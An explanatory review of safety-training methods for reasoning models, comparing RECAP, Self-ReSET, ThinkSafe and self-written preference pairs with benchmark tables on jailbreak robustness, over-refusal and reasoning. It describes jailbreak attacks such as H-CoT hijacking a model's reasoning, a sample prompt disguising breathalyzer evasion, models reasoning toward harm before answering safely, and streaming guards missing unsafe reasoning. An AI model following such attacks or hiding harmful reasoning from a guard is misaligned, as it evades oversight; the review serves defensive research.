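Peng and colleagues trained models with RECAP on prefixes from DSQwen-7B, then tested them on prefixes from DSQwen-1.5B. The models had learned more than the habits of a single generator, but the two generators are closely related. In a more demanding test, they trained a Qwen3-4B model separately with prefixes from a Llama model and from a Qwen-based one. The Llama prefixes worked as well as the Qwen-based ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that developers can generate prefixes once and reuse them for different models, which would make RECAP easy to adopt.

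That conclusion seems reasonable, but it answers a different question from the one about on-policy data. Neither source was the Qwen3-4B model in training. A Qwen-based generator may write in a more familiar style, but it makes its own mistakes, at its own points in the reasoning. The test therefore compares two kinds of borrowed error. It can't show whether the model's own current errors would have taught it more, less or the same. (Openings stored from a misbehaving version of the trained model, as He, Jiang and colleagues use, would come closer.)

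Some indirect evidence suggests that practice on another model's errors changes how a model handles its own. On WildJailbreak, where the model writes all of its own reasoning, GPT-4o judged that 74.2% of DSQwen-14B's chains of reasoning revised or questioned something earlier in the chain after RECAP training, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. When the model was given an opening written by another model, the first revision or question came in the first quarter of its own reasoning in only 31% of cases, so it hadn't merely learned to object where the supplied text ends. But a chain can revise a claim without having become unsafe, and the higher WildJailbreak score may partly reflect reasoning that starts better.

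An experiment in mathematics compared RL from the model's own partial solutions with RL from another model's. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, selected 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, kept the first 40% to 80% of it as an opening, and used RL to train the model to finish it. When tested on the original problems without an opening, the model was about 45 points more accurate than with the best alternative. Openings from a Qwen model were about as effective as openings from the Llama model itself.

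Setlur and colleagues also found that training only on problems with openings improved the model's accuracy when it was given no opening, although the transfer took longer when all the openings were long. Training could move the model away from the approach it was given. On one problem, the model at first used a theorem from the openings about 90% of the time, then gradually abandoned it for an approach it had initially used less than 2% of the time.

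These openings were correct and made impossible problems easier, whereas RECAP's are flawed and make easy prompts harder. Both methods leave the model at a point where some rollouts succeed and others fail, which is where group-based RL learns most. If this is the main reason they work, the source of a prefix matters less than how uncertain the outcome is after it. That would also explain why RECAP's model learned so little from safe openings.

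The analogy has limits. The Llama model's own openings were taken only from its rare successes before training, so they were neither current nor typical of its text. A half-finished correct proof gives the model information it lacked, while unsafe reasoning mostly gives it something to reject. Setlur and colleagues prove that training with openings leaves the best policy unchanged, but their proof requires the openings to come from correct solutions, so it doesn't extend to RECAP.

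## Reinforcement learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning

RECAP uses flawed openings collected before training starts, so the openings stay the same while the model changes. Self-ReSET, designed by Zhang and colleagues, collects its openings during training from the model's own rollouts. When the model's reasoning turns unsafe, the method saves the text up to that point, and the model has to continue from it within a few updates.

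Saving failures is useful because they become rare as the model gets safer. Ordinary RL penalizes a failed rollout once and moves on to the next prompt. Self-ReSET makes 16 more attempts that continue from the opening of the failed rollout, where the outcome is probably much less certain.

### The algorithm

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The method fills a batch of 64 from the buffer of stored openings, and adds ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty.
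2. The current model writes 16 rollouts for each item in the batch, continuing from the stored opening if there is one.
3. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, labels each final answer. The rollout scores 1 if the answer is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise.
4. A streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of the reasoning in rollouts that began from an ordinary prompt. Each label applies to all the reasoning up to that token.
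5. Two consecutive unsafe labels mark the chain of reasoning as a failure. The method cuts the chain at its first unsafe token and stores the opening together with the prompt.
6. If the buffer now holds more than 256 openings, it drops the oldest.
7. A DAPO update changes the probabilities of the tokens that the model has just written.

With $l_k = 1$ for an unsafe label at token $k$, the cutting point is

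$$t^* = \min\{k : l_k = 1\}, \quad\text{provided that } l_k = l_{k+1} = 1 \text{ for some } k$$

The streaming guard also has a "controversial" label, which Zhang and colleagues count as unsafe. It doesn't interrupt the model, since it reads the whole chain in one pass after the model has finished. (Taken literally, the formula cuts at the earliest unsafe label anywhere. A lone false alarm at token 40, followed by a real problem at token 900, would leave an opening of 40 harmless tokens. The software may well cut at the start of the consecutive pair, which would avoid this.)

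Rollouts that begin from a stored opening never add new openings to the buffer, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to prevent errors from producing more errors. Each stored opening leads to 16 continuations. If the method stored new openings from the failed continuations, and more than one in 16 failed, each opening would add more than one new opening on average. The buffer would then never empty, and because it has priority over ordinary prompts, the model would stop seeing them.

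With this rule in place, the amount of recovery practice adjusts to how often the model fails. Suppose that half of the prompts are harmful and that a fraction $f$ of the model's reasoning on them turns unsafe. An ordinary prompt then leaves $16 \times 0.5 \times f = 8f$ openings on average. If the model uses each opening once and the buffer doesn't overflow, the share of training that starts from stored openings is

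$$\frac{8f}{1+8f}$$

This figure is 80% when half of the reasoning on harmful prompts turns unsafe, 29% when 5% does, and 7% when 1% does. RECAP instead attaches openings to half of the safety prompts throughout training.

### One opening in training

One of Zhang and colleagues' test prompts asks for an intellectual puzzle in Italian whose solution is a way to mislead a breathalyzer. Before safety training, DSLlama-8B never questions the request. It invents a riddle that the user didn't supply, spends several paragraphs translating it, and moves on to ways of fooling the device. (They count the answer as unsafe, although its method would, if anything, make a sober person appear drunk.)

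This disguised request is a convenient illustration, though it probably wasn't in the training data, where the harmful prompts were direct requests. Suppose the guard labels tokens 350 and 351 unsafe, where the reasoning moves from translation to ideas for fooling the device. The rollout scores 0, and the update makes its tokens less likely. The method also stores the prompt with the first 350 tokens of reasoning.

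A step or two later, a slightly different version of the model receives the prompt and those 350 tokens and writes 16 continuations. Suppose that three question the purpose of the riddle and refuse, while the other 13 describe a method. The mean score is 0.1875, so each refusal gets an advantage of +2.08 and each harmful answer gets -0.48. The update raises the probability of everything the three refusals wrote after token 350, including the words that shift from the riddle to a refusal. The prompt returns on the next pass through the list, and if the model then fails in a new way, the opening of that response is added to the buffer.

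After training, DSLlama-8B's reasoning on the same prompt began by calling the request "a bit concerning". It then moved towards helping because the user might be a student curious about countermeasures. A few sentences later, it described the wording as more like a trick question and considered how someone could misuse the information, and the model refused.

On another test prompt, a request for a persuasive news article about a supposed leaked recording of a politician, the trained model never turned unsafe. Training can therefore raise a safety score by improving recovery or by making bad openings rarer, and the total score doesn't distinguish between the two.

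### Results on the main benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained DSQwen-7B, DSLlama-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 prompts from STAR-1 and WildJailbreak's training set. In testing, they used Llama Guard 3 to judge safety and GPT-4o to judge refusals. These were not the judges used in training, so it is less likely that the models had only learned to satisfy one guard. For jailbreak tests, they used WildJailbreak, Fortress, a set of 200 prompts covering 20 attack methods, and StrongReject requests rewritten by an attack model called Jailbreak-R1.

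The table gives percentages, and higher is better in every column. The XSTest column shows how often the model helped with harmless requests.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B, none | 23.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 91.2 | 51.9 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 92.4 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| DAPO | 86.1 | 70.5 | 66.4 | 95.2 | 50.2 |
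| RECAP | 86.9 | 74.9 | 69.5 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| Self-ReSET | 85.1 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 96.4 | 52.9 |
| DSLlama-8B, none | 30.1 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 96.4 | 44.4 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 72.6 | 85.2 | 47.1 |
| DAPO | 97.3 | 87.8 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 46.5 |
| RECAP | 97.8 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 94.4 | 43.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.4 | 94.6 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 63.3 | 56.0 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 98.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 87.6 | 46.0 |
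| DAPO | 89.0 | 82.8 | 62.7 | 98.5 | 60.0 |
| RECAP | 84.7 | 80.2 | 62.5 | 96.2 | 62.1 |
| Self-ReSET | 98.1 | 95.1 | 77.2 | 96.4 | 62.3 |

Self-ReSET had the best score on all four jailbreak tests for all three models. Its average lead over DAPO, which is also on-policy but has no stored openings, was 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. These results are impressive given that the models were trained on plain harmful requests, but Qwen3-8B still gave unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of the Fortress prompts.

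Self-ReSET did less well on undisguised requests. On HarmBench, DSQwen-7B was slightly less safe after Self-ReSET than after DAPO or RECAP, and 7 points less safe than after SFT on STAR-1. On StrongReject, DSLlama-8B scored 98.0% with Self-ReSET, 98.9% with RECAP, 99.3% with DAPO and 99.8% with STAR-1. A model that refuses at once doesn't need to recover, which may explain why recovery practice adds little here. But models trained on STAR-1 also refused many more harmless prompts.

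Self-ReSET did not cause serious over-refusal. Two of the three models trained with it complied with more XSTest prompts than they did before training, even though Self-ReSET has no equivalent of RECAP's over-cautious openings. The third, Qwen3-8B, lost 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 under DAPO. Mathematical ability seems unaffected. The apparent gains on AIME 2024 are small for a test with 30 problems, and the three models' average scores on AIME 2025 changed by -0.2, +0.4 and -0.8 points.

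Zhang and colleagues also report that Self-ReSET needs fewer training prompts than DAPO to reach the same level of safety. Counting prompts slightly favors Self-ReSET, because one prompt can supply many stored openings, each with 16 more rollouts. For the two DeepSeek-distilled models, the judge in this comparison was also the guard that supplied the training reward.

### Recovery from longer and subtler openings

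To test recovery directly, Zhang and colleagues took openings of various lengths from unsafe reasoning about WildJailbreak prompts and had the models continue from there. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were safe. "Full" means the model received an entire unsafe reasoning chain.

| Model and training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B, DAPO | 31.3 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
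| DSQwen-7B, RECAP | 38.9 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| DSQwen-7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| DSLlama-8B, DAPO | 52.8 | 35.8 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| DSLlama-8B, RECAP | 72.4 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| DSLlama-8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 56.6 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 81.1 |

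Self-ReSET has the highest recovery rate at every length. Between 50 tokens and the full chain, its rate was stable on Qwen3-8B but fell by almost half on DSQwen-7B and by 19 points on DSLlama-8B, although Zhang and colleagues describe its recovery as stable across lengths.

The test may not measure each model's own current errors, although the paper calls the openings self-generated. For each model, the percentages are consistent with using the same set of chains for the untrained version and the three trained ones: 131 chains for DSQwen-7B, 123 for DSLlama-8B and 106 for Qwen3-8B. These numbers are close to how many of the 250 WildJailbreak test prompts each untrained model failed, so the untrained models probably wrote the chains.

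If so, the training and test openings for DSQwen-7B came from the same model, because RECAP's openings for harmful prompts were also generated by the untrained DSQwen-7B. After RECAP, DSQwen-7B recovered from only 19.8% of the 500-token openings, compared with 45.0% after Self-ReSET. Being tested on openings from an unfamiliar model can hardly explain that gap, although the jailbreak prompts in the test were harder than the requests in training.

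The "full" column also shows that a safe answer doesn't require safe reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered safely 81.1% of the time after an entire chain of unsafe reasoning. Like RECAP, Self-ReSET scores only the final answer, so models trained with it may also keep reasoning towards harm and then answer safely, as Zhou and colleagues found with RECAP. Zhang and colleagues' measure of recovery wouldn't detect this, because it only counts how many of the chains that the streaming guard flags in ordinary use lead to a safe answer. Self-ReSET had the highest rate on this measure on both WildJailbreak and Fortress.

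A harder test used H-CoT, a jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside seemingly harmless reasoning, so that the model skips its usual check of whether the request is safe. The percentages of safe answers were:

| Training | DSQwen-7B | DSLlama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DAPO | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| RECAP | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Self-ReSET | 23.5 | 37.0 |

The improvement is large, but the attack still succeeded against Self-ReSET in 63% to 76.5% of cases. The hijacked reasoning was also based on DeepSeek-R1's rather than that of the tested models. Training on a model's own failures therefore helped it handle text in another model's style, much as RECAP's training on borrowed errors helped with reasoning that the model wrote itself. Later work suggests that the attack's success rate could be reduced much further. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on another safety-training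 method, reports that H-CoT's success rate fell from 72–100% to 0–18% across its target models, even though they were not trained on that kind of attack.

### How reliable is the streaming guard?

Self-ReSET can store a failure only if the guard flags it. Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 pieces of reasoning from WildJailbreak, treating GPT-4o's judgements as correct. They found that 94.2% of the pieces the guard flagged were unsafe. The guard wrongly flagged 104 safe pieces and missed 904 unsafe ones, for an accuracy of 65.7%.

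The 94.2% is high partly because most of the sample was unsafe. Together, these figures imply that about 88% of it was unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have been right 88% of the time. They also imply that the guard flagged about 30% of the safe pieces and missed about 35% of the unsafe ones. If these error rates stayed the same later in training, but only 10% of the model's reasoning was unsafe by then, only about one in five of the openings in the buffer would be unsafe.

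That is only a rough guide. Half of the training prompts are harmless, and the guard probably raises fewer false alarms on those than on reasoning about jailbreaks, but a long chain of reasoning gives it many chances to raise one. False alarms would matter, since Peng and colleagues found that training from safe openings made a model much less robust than training without openings.

The guard can also miss failures. If it misses the first unsafe sentence but catches a later one, the stored opening is just longer than intended. But if it can't detect some kind of harm at all, the buffer will never contain it. The guard that scores the answers belongs to the same family and may miss the same harm, so training would reward the harmful answers too. Requiring five consecutive labels instead of two reduced false alarms only from 104 to 81, and misses rose from 904 to 990. Zhang and colleagues suggest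 that detectors built around the model's own unsafe states, for example by reading its internal activations, might do better.

### What the comparison with RECAP isolates

Zhang and colleagues attribute Self-ReSET's advantage to training on the model's own current failures. But their version of RECAP differs from Self-ReSET in several ways.

| | RECAP, as rebuilt | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the openings | DSQwen-7B, or a fine-tuned version of it | The model in training |
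| Age of the openings | Fixed before training | A few updates |
| Where an opening ends | At a set length of 500 | At the first token that the guard flags |
| Prompts with openings | Half, chosen in advance | Prompts on which the model has just failed |
| When they appear | Mixed with ordinary prompts | Before any ordinary prompts |
| Harmless prompts | Over-cautious openings | No openings unless the guard flags the reasoning |

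Any of these could have affected the results. For example, Self-ReSET spends more of its training on prompts that the model currently gets wrong, which might help even without the openings. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with a frozen buffer, one with another model's openings, or one that repeated the failed prompts from the beginning.

The results for the separate models give some indirect evidence that who wrote the openings is not the main factor. If it were, RECAP should have come closest to Self-ReSET on DSQwen-7B, where its openings for harmful prompts came from the same model before training. But averaged over the four jailbreak tests, Self-ReSET led by 12.4 points on DSQwen-7B, compared with 11.7 on Qwen3-8B and 3.3 on DSLlama-8B, where RECAP's openings were all borrowed. DSLlama-8B had less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. On WildJailbreak,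 Self-ReSET eliminated 65% of the failures that remained after RECAP for DSQwen-7B, but only 23% for DSLlama-8B. Self-ReSET's advantage therefore probably comes largely from something else, such as fresher openings, better cutting points or more practice on failed prompts.

It's also unclear how well the rebuilt RECAP represents the original, whose code wasn't public at the time, though it is now. Peng and colleagues used a guard to select unsafe openings. The description of the rebuilt version mentions no such filter, and DSQwen-7B reasons safely about some harmful requests, so the openings may have included safe ones. The rebuilt version also used Self-ReSET's yes-or-no reward. In the original experiments, switching to a yes-or-no reward for safety lowered RECAP's WildJailbreak score on DSLlama-8B from 88.8% to 82.2%. Using the same reward for both methods makes the comparison fairer in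 one way but removes a useful part of RECAP.

This matters most for Qwen3-8B, on which the rebuilt RECAP did slightly worse than DAPO. Zhang and colleagues infer that fixed openings become less useful as models get better at reasoning. But in Peng and colleagues' original tests on the smaller Qwen3-4B, RECAP scored 90.7% on WildJailbreak and DAPO scored 80.7%. The models and training set-ups differed, but given the original result, a faulty reproduction is at least as plausible an explanation as a general limit on fixed openings.

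The amount of training is also uncertain. DAPO and RECAP made six passes over the prompts, while Self-ReSET made three. If steps that draw on the buffer don't count towards a pass, Self-ReSET may still have made as many updates as the other two. The number of updates would be equal if ordinary prompts left an average of one stored opening each.

### Evidence from mathematics and software agents

Several papers from 2026 try similar ideas outside safety, and some vary one factor at a time. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, come closest to testing freshness. They took 2,147 mathematics problems that DSQwen-1.5B solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts and kept one failed attempt at each. They cut each failed attempt at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and used RL to train the model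 to finish from there.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. RL on the same problems without the openings reached only 40.7%, so the gain came from the openings, not from the choice of problems. When progress stopped after 600 updates, Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the improved model and continued. Accuracy rose to 45.0%, while further training on the old openings never beat 44.5%. In this experiment, starting from a failure was worth almost 4 points and refreshing the failures about half a point. (The refresh also changed which problems were in the training set, so even the half point may not be purely due to freshness.)

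Training on bad openings also seems to have made the model slightly too likely to abandon good ones. Providing the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 20 for the untrained model. In safety training, this tendency might show up as over-refusal.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found another effect of the data's age. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base starting from the openings of wrong solutions, and measured how much an opening of fixed relative length reduced the model's accuracy. Openings from the model before RL reduced accuracy by an average of 14.9 points over training, compared with 6.9 for openings from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But the effect of the model's own openings faded much faster. By the last 200 of 1,200 updates, they reduced accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the weaker model's openings. This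 supports the premise that a model's errors shift during training, and it suggests that a frozen set of the model's own failures becomes easier especially quickly.

The borrowed errors also led to slightly higher scores in training runs that adjusted the length of each opening to the model's progress. The average was 42.2% with the weaker model's errors, compared with 40.7% with the model's own old errors, 40.5% with random tokens and 39.6% for RL without openings. Xu and colleagues didn't test fresh errors from the current model, so the result is evidence against using a model's own stored errors but doesn't test Self-ReSET's approach. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) suggests that borrowed openings might help because a useful opening takes the model away from its habitual, overconfident reasoning while remaining plausible. This is almost the opposite of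 the argument for using the model's own text.

The evidence on where to cut is mixed. Zhang and colleagues say that cutting before the model fully commits to unsafe reasoning makes recovery easier to learn, but they report no comparison with other cutting points. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B resumed its own failed attempts at competition problems from ten different points. In the examples shown, it often succeeded from early points, but its success rate then fell sharply and stayed low. A late cut could therefore make every rollout fail, leaving group-based RL nothing to learn from. Yet Kim and colleagues got similar results whether they cut failures at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, with average accuracy between 43.9% and 44.3%.

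The cleanest test of whether authorship matters uses command-line agents. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) compares four training sets for Qwen3.5-9B that cover the same tasks but have openings written by different models. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, wrote every continuation, and the loss covered only the continuations. Averaged over three runs, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of test tasks when trained with its own openings, 31.5% and 31.8% with those of two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% with GLM-5.2's. Results with the larger Qwen models' openings varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so only the advantage over GLM-5.2's openings looks reasonably solid. The continuations were also fixed demonstrations, and the results might differ under RL.

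Fresh openings take little compute to produce when the model only writes text, but more when it acts. *MiRL* (2026) applies RL from stored misbehavior to command-line agents. To restart from an opening, it reruns each earlier command in a fresh copy of the environment, and it discards the opening if any output differs. Building a fixed dataset from the model's failures takes less compute. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cuts failed attempts partway through, samples new continuations and keeps only those that reach the right answer.

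### An experiment that would separate the factors

A direct test for safety could train two models side by side, for example DSQwen-7B and DSLlama-8B, with the same prompts, guard, cutting rule, reward and number of updates. Each model would train under four conditions:

- **Own current openings:** the model uses its own buffer, as in Self-ReSET.
- **Borrowed current openings:** the model uses the other model's buffer, so the author changes but the openings are equally fresh.
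- **Own old openings:** the model uses failures that it wrote before training.
- **No openings:** the model starts again from the beginning of the prompts that it has just failed.

The comparison would need to account for how difficult the openings are to recover from. The model may learn less from old openings simply because it now recovers from them every time, and another model's openings may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to which model wrote them. Researchers could run the comparison once with unselected openings, and once with openings selected so that the model recovers equally often in each condition. The first run would show which method works best in practice, and the second would show whether an opening's source or age matters beyond its difficulty.

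The final tests should include reasoning that each model writes itself under attack, as well as openings from a third model that neither has trained on. Several runs per condition would also help, because Zhang and colleagues report a single score for each method and don't report how much it varies between training runs. They say a typical run takes about 150 hours on an H100 GPU. Training two models three times under each of four conditions would therefore take roughly 3,600 hours, or double that with the difficulty-matched version.

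## Safe demonstrations the model writes for itself

Self-ReSET's training text differs from a fixed expert dataset in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model being trained writes the text itself, so the text resembles its normal output. The model also writes new text throughout training, so the data keeps up as the model changes. A developer can get the first difference without the second by having the model write all of its safe answers before training starts.

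Training a model on safe demonstrations it writes itself might damage its other abilities less than training it on a larger model's answers. ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues, is the clearest example in safety training.

### How ThinkSafe makes its data

A frozen copy of the model writes one answer, including its reasoning, to each prompt. For harmful prompts only, an added line tells the copy to refuse. SFT then trains the model for three passes over the answers that a guard accepts, with the added line removed from the prompts.

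The added line accounts for most of the safe answers. Without it, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 68% of HarmBench's requests. When the line was added, the guard rejected only 4.8% of the same model's answers to the harmful training prompts, and 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's. These models can already refuse harmful requests, and the line gets them to do it. Lee and colleagues warn that this may fail with base models that have had no safety training.

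They also tried leaving the line out. In that version, the copy wrote five answers to each bare prompt, and they kept a prompt only if the guard accepted all five. Qwen3-8B ended up no safer than before training. However, requiring five safe answers keeps 77% of the prompts that the model answers safely 95% of the time, and only 0.03% of those it answers safely 20% of the time. The test therefore removed the difficult prompts as well as the instruction, so it doesn't show how well safe answers to those prompts would have worked if the model had written them without the instruction.

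### The closest distribution that the guard accepts

Lee and colleagues need only a few lines to prove the lemma behind ThinkSafe, that a model's own filtered answers are the closest acceptable ones to the original model. For a given prompt, let $S$ be the set of answers that the guard accepts, and let $\alpha$ be the total probability that the frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to them. Discarding the rejected answers and rescaling the rest gives the model's own filtered distribution, $\pi^+_{\text{ref}}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\alpha$ for $y$ in $S$. Now take any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted answers. Substituting $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\,\pi^+_{\text{ref}}$ into the definition of KL gives

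$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y\in S} r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,\pi^+_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi^+_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the same for every $r$. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $r$ is the model's own filtered distribution.

Suppose the guard accepts 20% of a model's answers to some prompt. The minimum KL divergence is then $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Suppose also that the accepted answers are a curt refusal, which the model gives 15% of the time, and a reasoned refusal, which it gives 5% of the time.

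| Source of the safe answers | Curt refusals | Reasoned refusals | Excess (nats) | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own filtered answers | 75% | 25% | 0 | 1.61 |
| The model under an instruction | 50% | 50% | 0.14 | 1.75 |
| A teacher | 10% | 90% | 0.95 | 2.56 |

The middle row corresponds to ThinkSafe, whose instruction changes how often the copy gives each safe answer. The instruction multiplies each accepted answer's probability by some factor. If $V$ is the variance of that factor divided by the square of its mean, the excess is at most $\log(1+V)$. Here $V$ is 1/3, so the bound is 0.29. ThinkSafe's data is therefore closer to the original model than a teacher's only if the instruction distorts the answers less than the teacher's preferences do. That seems likely in most cases, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

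Lee and colleagues measured how predictable each dataset was to the frozen model. Qwen3-1.7B gave a typical token in ThinkSafe's data a probability of about 65%, compared with 14% for STAR-1. This is an indirect measure of the excess, because repetitive text is also predictable, whoever wrote it.

The lemma leaves open whether the closest safe distribution is the best one to learn. In the example, the teacher's reasoned refusals might well hold up better under attack, and the lemma counts them only as a cost. It also describes the distribution that the examples come from, not the model that results from training. For harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues bound the change in the model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

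$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

where $\delta$ is the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the trained model. If the guard accepts 99% of answers and $\delta$ is 0.02, the score could still change by 11 percentage points. Because $\delta$ covers a whole answer, often thousands of tokens long, it could easily reach 2 nats, and the bound is then useless. It also applies only to prompts like those in training, so it can't guarantee that a model trained on safety prompts will keep its ability in mathematics.

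### Results against larger teachers

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with SFT on SafeChain and STAR-1, datasets whose answers come from larger models. The first number in each cell is a safety average, where lower is better. It combines the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak with the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. The second number is average accuracy on four reasoning tests, where higher is better.

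| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 / 44.95 | 45.27 / 39.86 | 41.92 / 41.69 | 29.65 / 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 / 64.87 | 37.58 / 60.93 | 25.61 / 65.02 | 17.38 / 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 / 74.47 | 31.64 / 73.93 | 20.36 / 74.62 | 5.05 / 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 / 76.08 | 29.44 / 78.68 | 15.44 / 78.59 | 4.50 / 78.42 |
| DSQwen-1.5B | 50.24 / 53.77 | 45.83 / 53.54 | 47.66 / 52.20 | 42.20 / 57.30 |
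| DSQwen-7B | 43.73 / 69.18 | 37.97 / 69.30 | 38.02 / 68.19 | 29.46 / 69.61 |
| DSLlama-8B | 39.11 / 67.68 | 33.73 / 64.07 | 13.59 / 64.51 | 19.09 / 67.57 |

ThinkSafe was the safest of the three on every model except DSLlama-8B, where STAR-1 was safer but lowered reasoning by 3 points. ThinkSafe never reduced reasoning by more than 1 point. The teachers' data reduced reasoning more on several models, but on Qwen3-8B it improved reasoning about as much as ThinkSafe did.

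ThinkSafe and SafeChain use the same prompts, but only ThinkSafe instructs the model writing the responses to refuse, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. The instruction could explain much of the safety gap. After training on SafeChain, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 39% of StrongReject's requests, up from 4% before.

Lee and colleagues ran a better test, in which DSQwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B each wrote refusals under the same instruction and then trained on the other's data. DSQwen-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's answers, compared with 8.0 points with its own. DSQwen-7B improved by about 25 points with answers from Qwen3-8B and 14 with its own. However, training on another model's answers reduced reasoning in every exchange, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when it trained on DSQwen-1.5B's. In these pairs, self-written data preserved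 abilities better, but data from a model that was better at refusing improved safety more.

The demonstrations also need to resemble the model's normal writing, even when the model wrote every word. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals and kept only the final answers, DSLlama-8B's safety average worsened from 19.1 to 33.7, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. These models would seldom refuse without reasoning first, so the edited data no longer matched how they normally write.

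None of these tests measures recovery, which the filtered data gives the model hardly any chance to practise.

### Writing the data once or throughout training

Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample from the current model, on-policy self-distillation and GRPO with rewards from a guard model and rewards for correctly formatted reasoning. They ran this comparison only on Qwen3-0.6B. The times include data generation.

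| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL loss on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe took about one-seventh as long as GRPO and produced a safer model with slightly weaker reasoning. But the GRPO training did not use the refusal instruction, so the model could find good refusals only by sampling them without it. The GRPO reward also did not count helpfulness.

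Self-distillation is a fairer comparison because it uses the same instruction and the same frozen copy. Sampling throughout training improved safety by less than 1 point and reasoning by less than 2, and took 12 times as long. The loss also differs, so even these gains may not be due to the sampling. The modified version of ThinkSafe, which keeps the model's predictions on harmless answers close to the frozen copy's, closed most of the reasoning gap without new sampling.

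These times depend heavily on the software and settings, and results on one very small model may not carry over to larger ones. Fu and colleagues report a larger average advantage for their own self-distillation method, OPSA, over ThinkSafe (4.0 points on safety and 3.0 on reasoning), although ThinkSafe has slightly better reasoning on a model in *EOPSA* (2026).

### Preference pairs and superficial cues

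The same question arises for preference pairs. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these pairs work badly for safety when the chosen answer comes from a strong model and the rejected one comes from the model being trained.

They first gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same supervised training. They then built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety prompts and trained the models on each set with DPO. For the self-written set, each model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts on each trained model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The averages below are calculated from their results for the six models.

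| Source of the pairs | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer from the human-labelled dataset, rejected from the model | 57% | 31–69% |
| Chosen from a larger model, rejected from the model | 55% | 33–69% |
| Chosen from GPT-4o, rejected from the model | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
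| Best and worst from all 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

Self-written pairs gave the lowest rate for every model. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pairing answers from different models lets the trained model rely on superficial cues. If every chosen answer sounds like GPT-4o, a model can lower the DPO loss by learning GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe. Consistent with this, the loss on GPT-4o pairs dropped to almost zero within the first few steps, while the loss on self-written pairs fell slowly. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. Across datasets, models were safest when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to tell apart. Pairs with answers that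 were too similar probably carried little information about safety.

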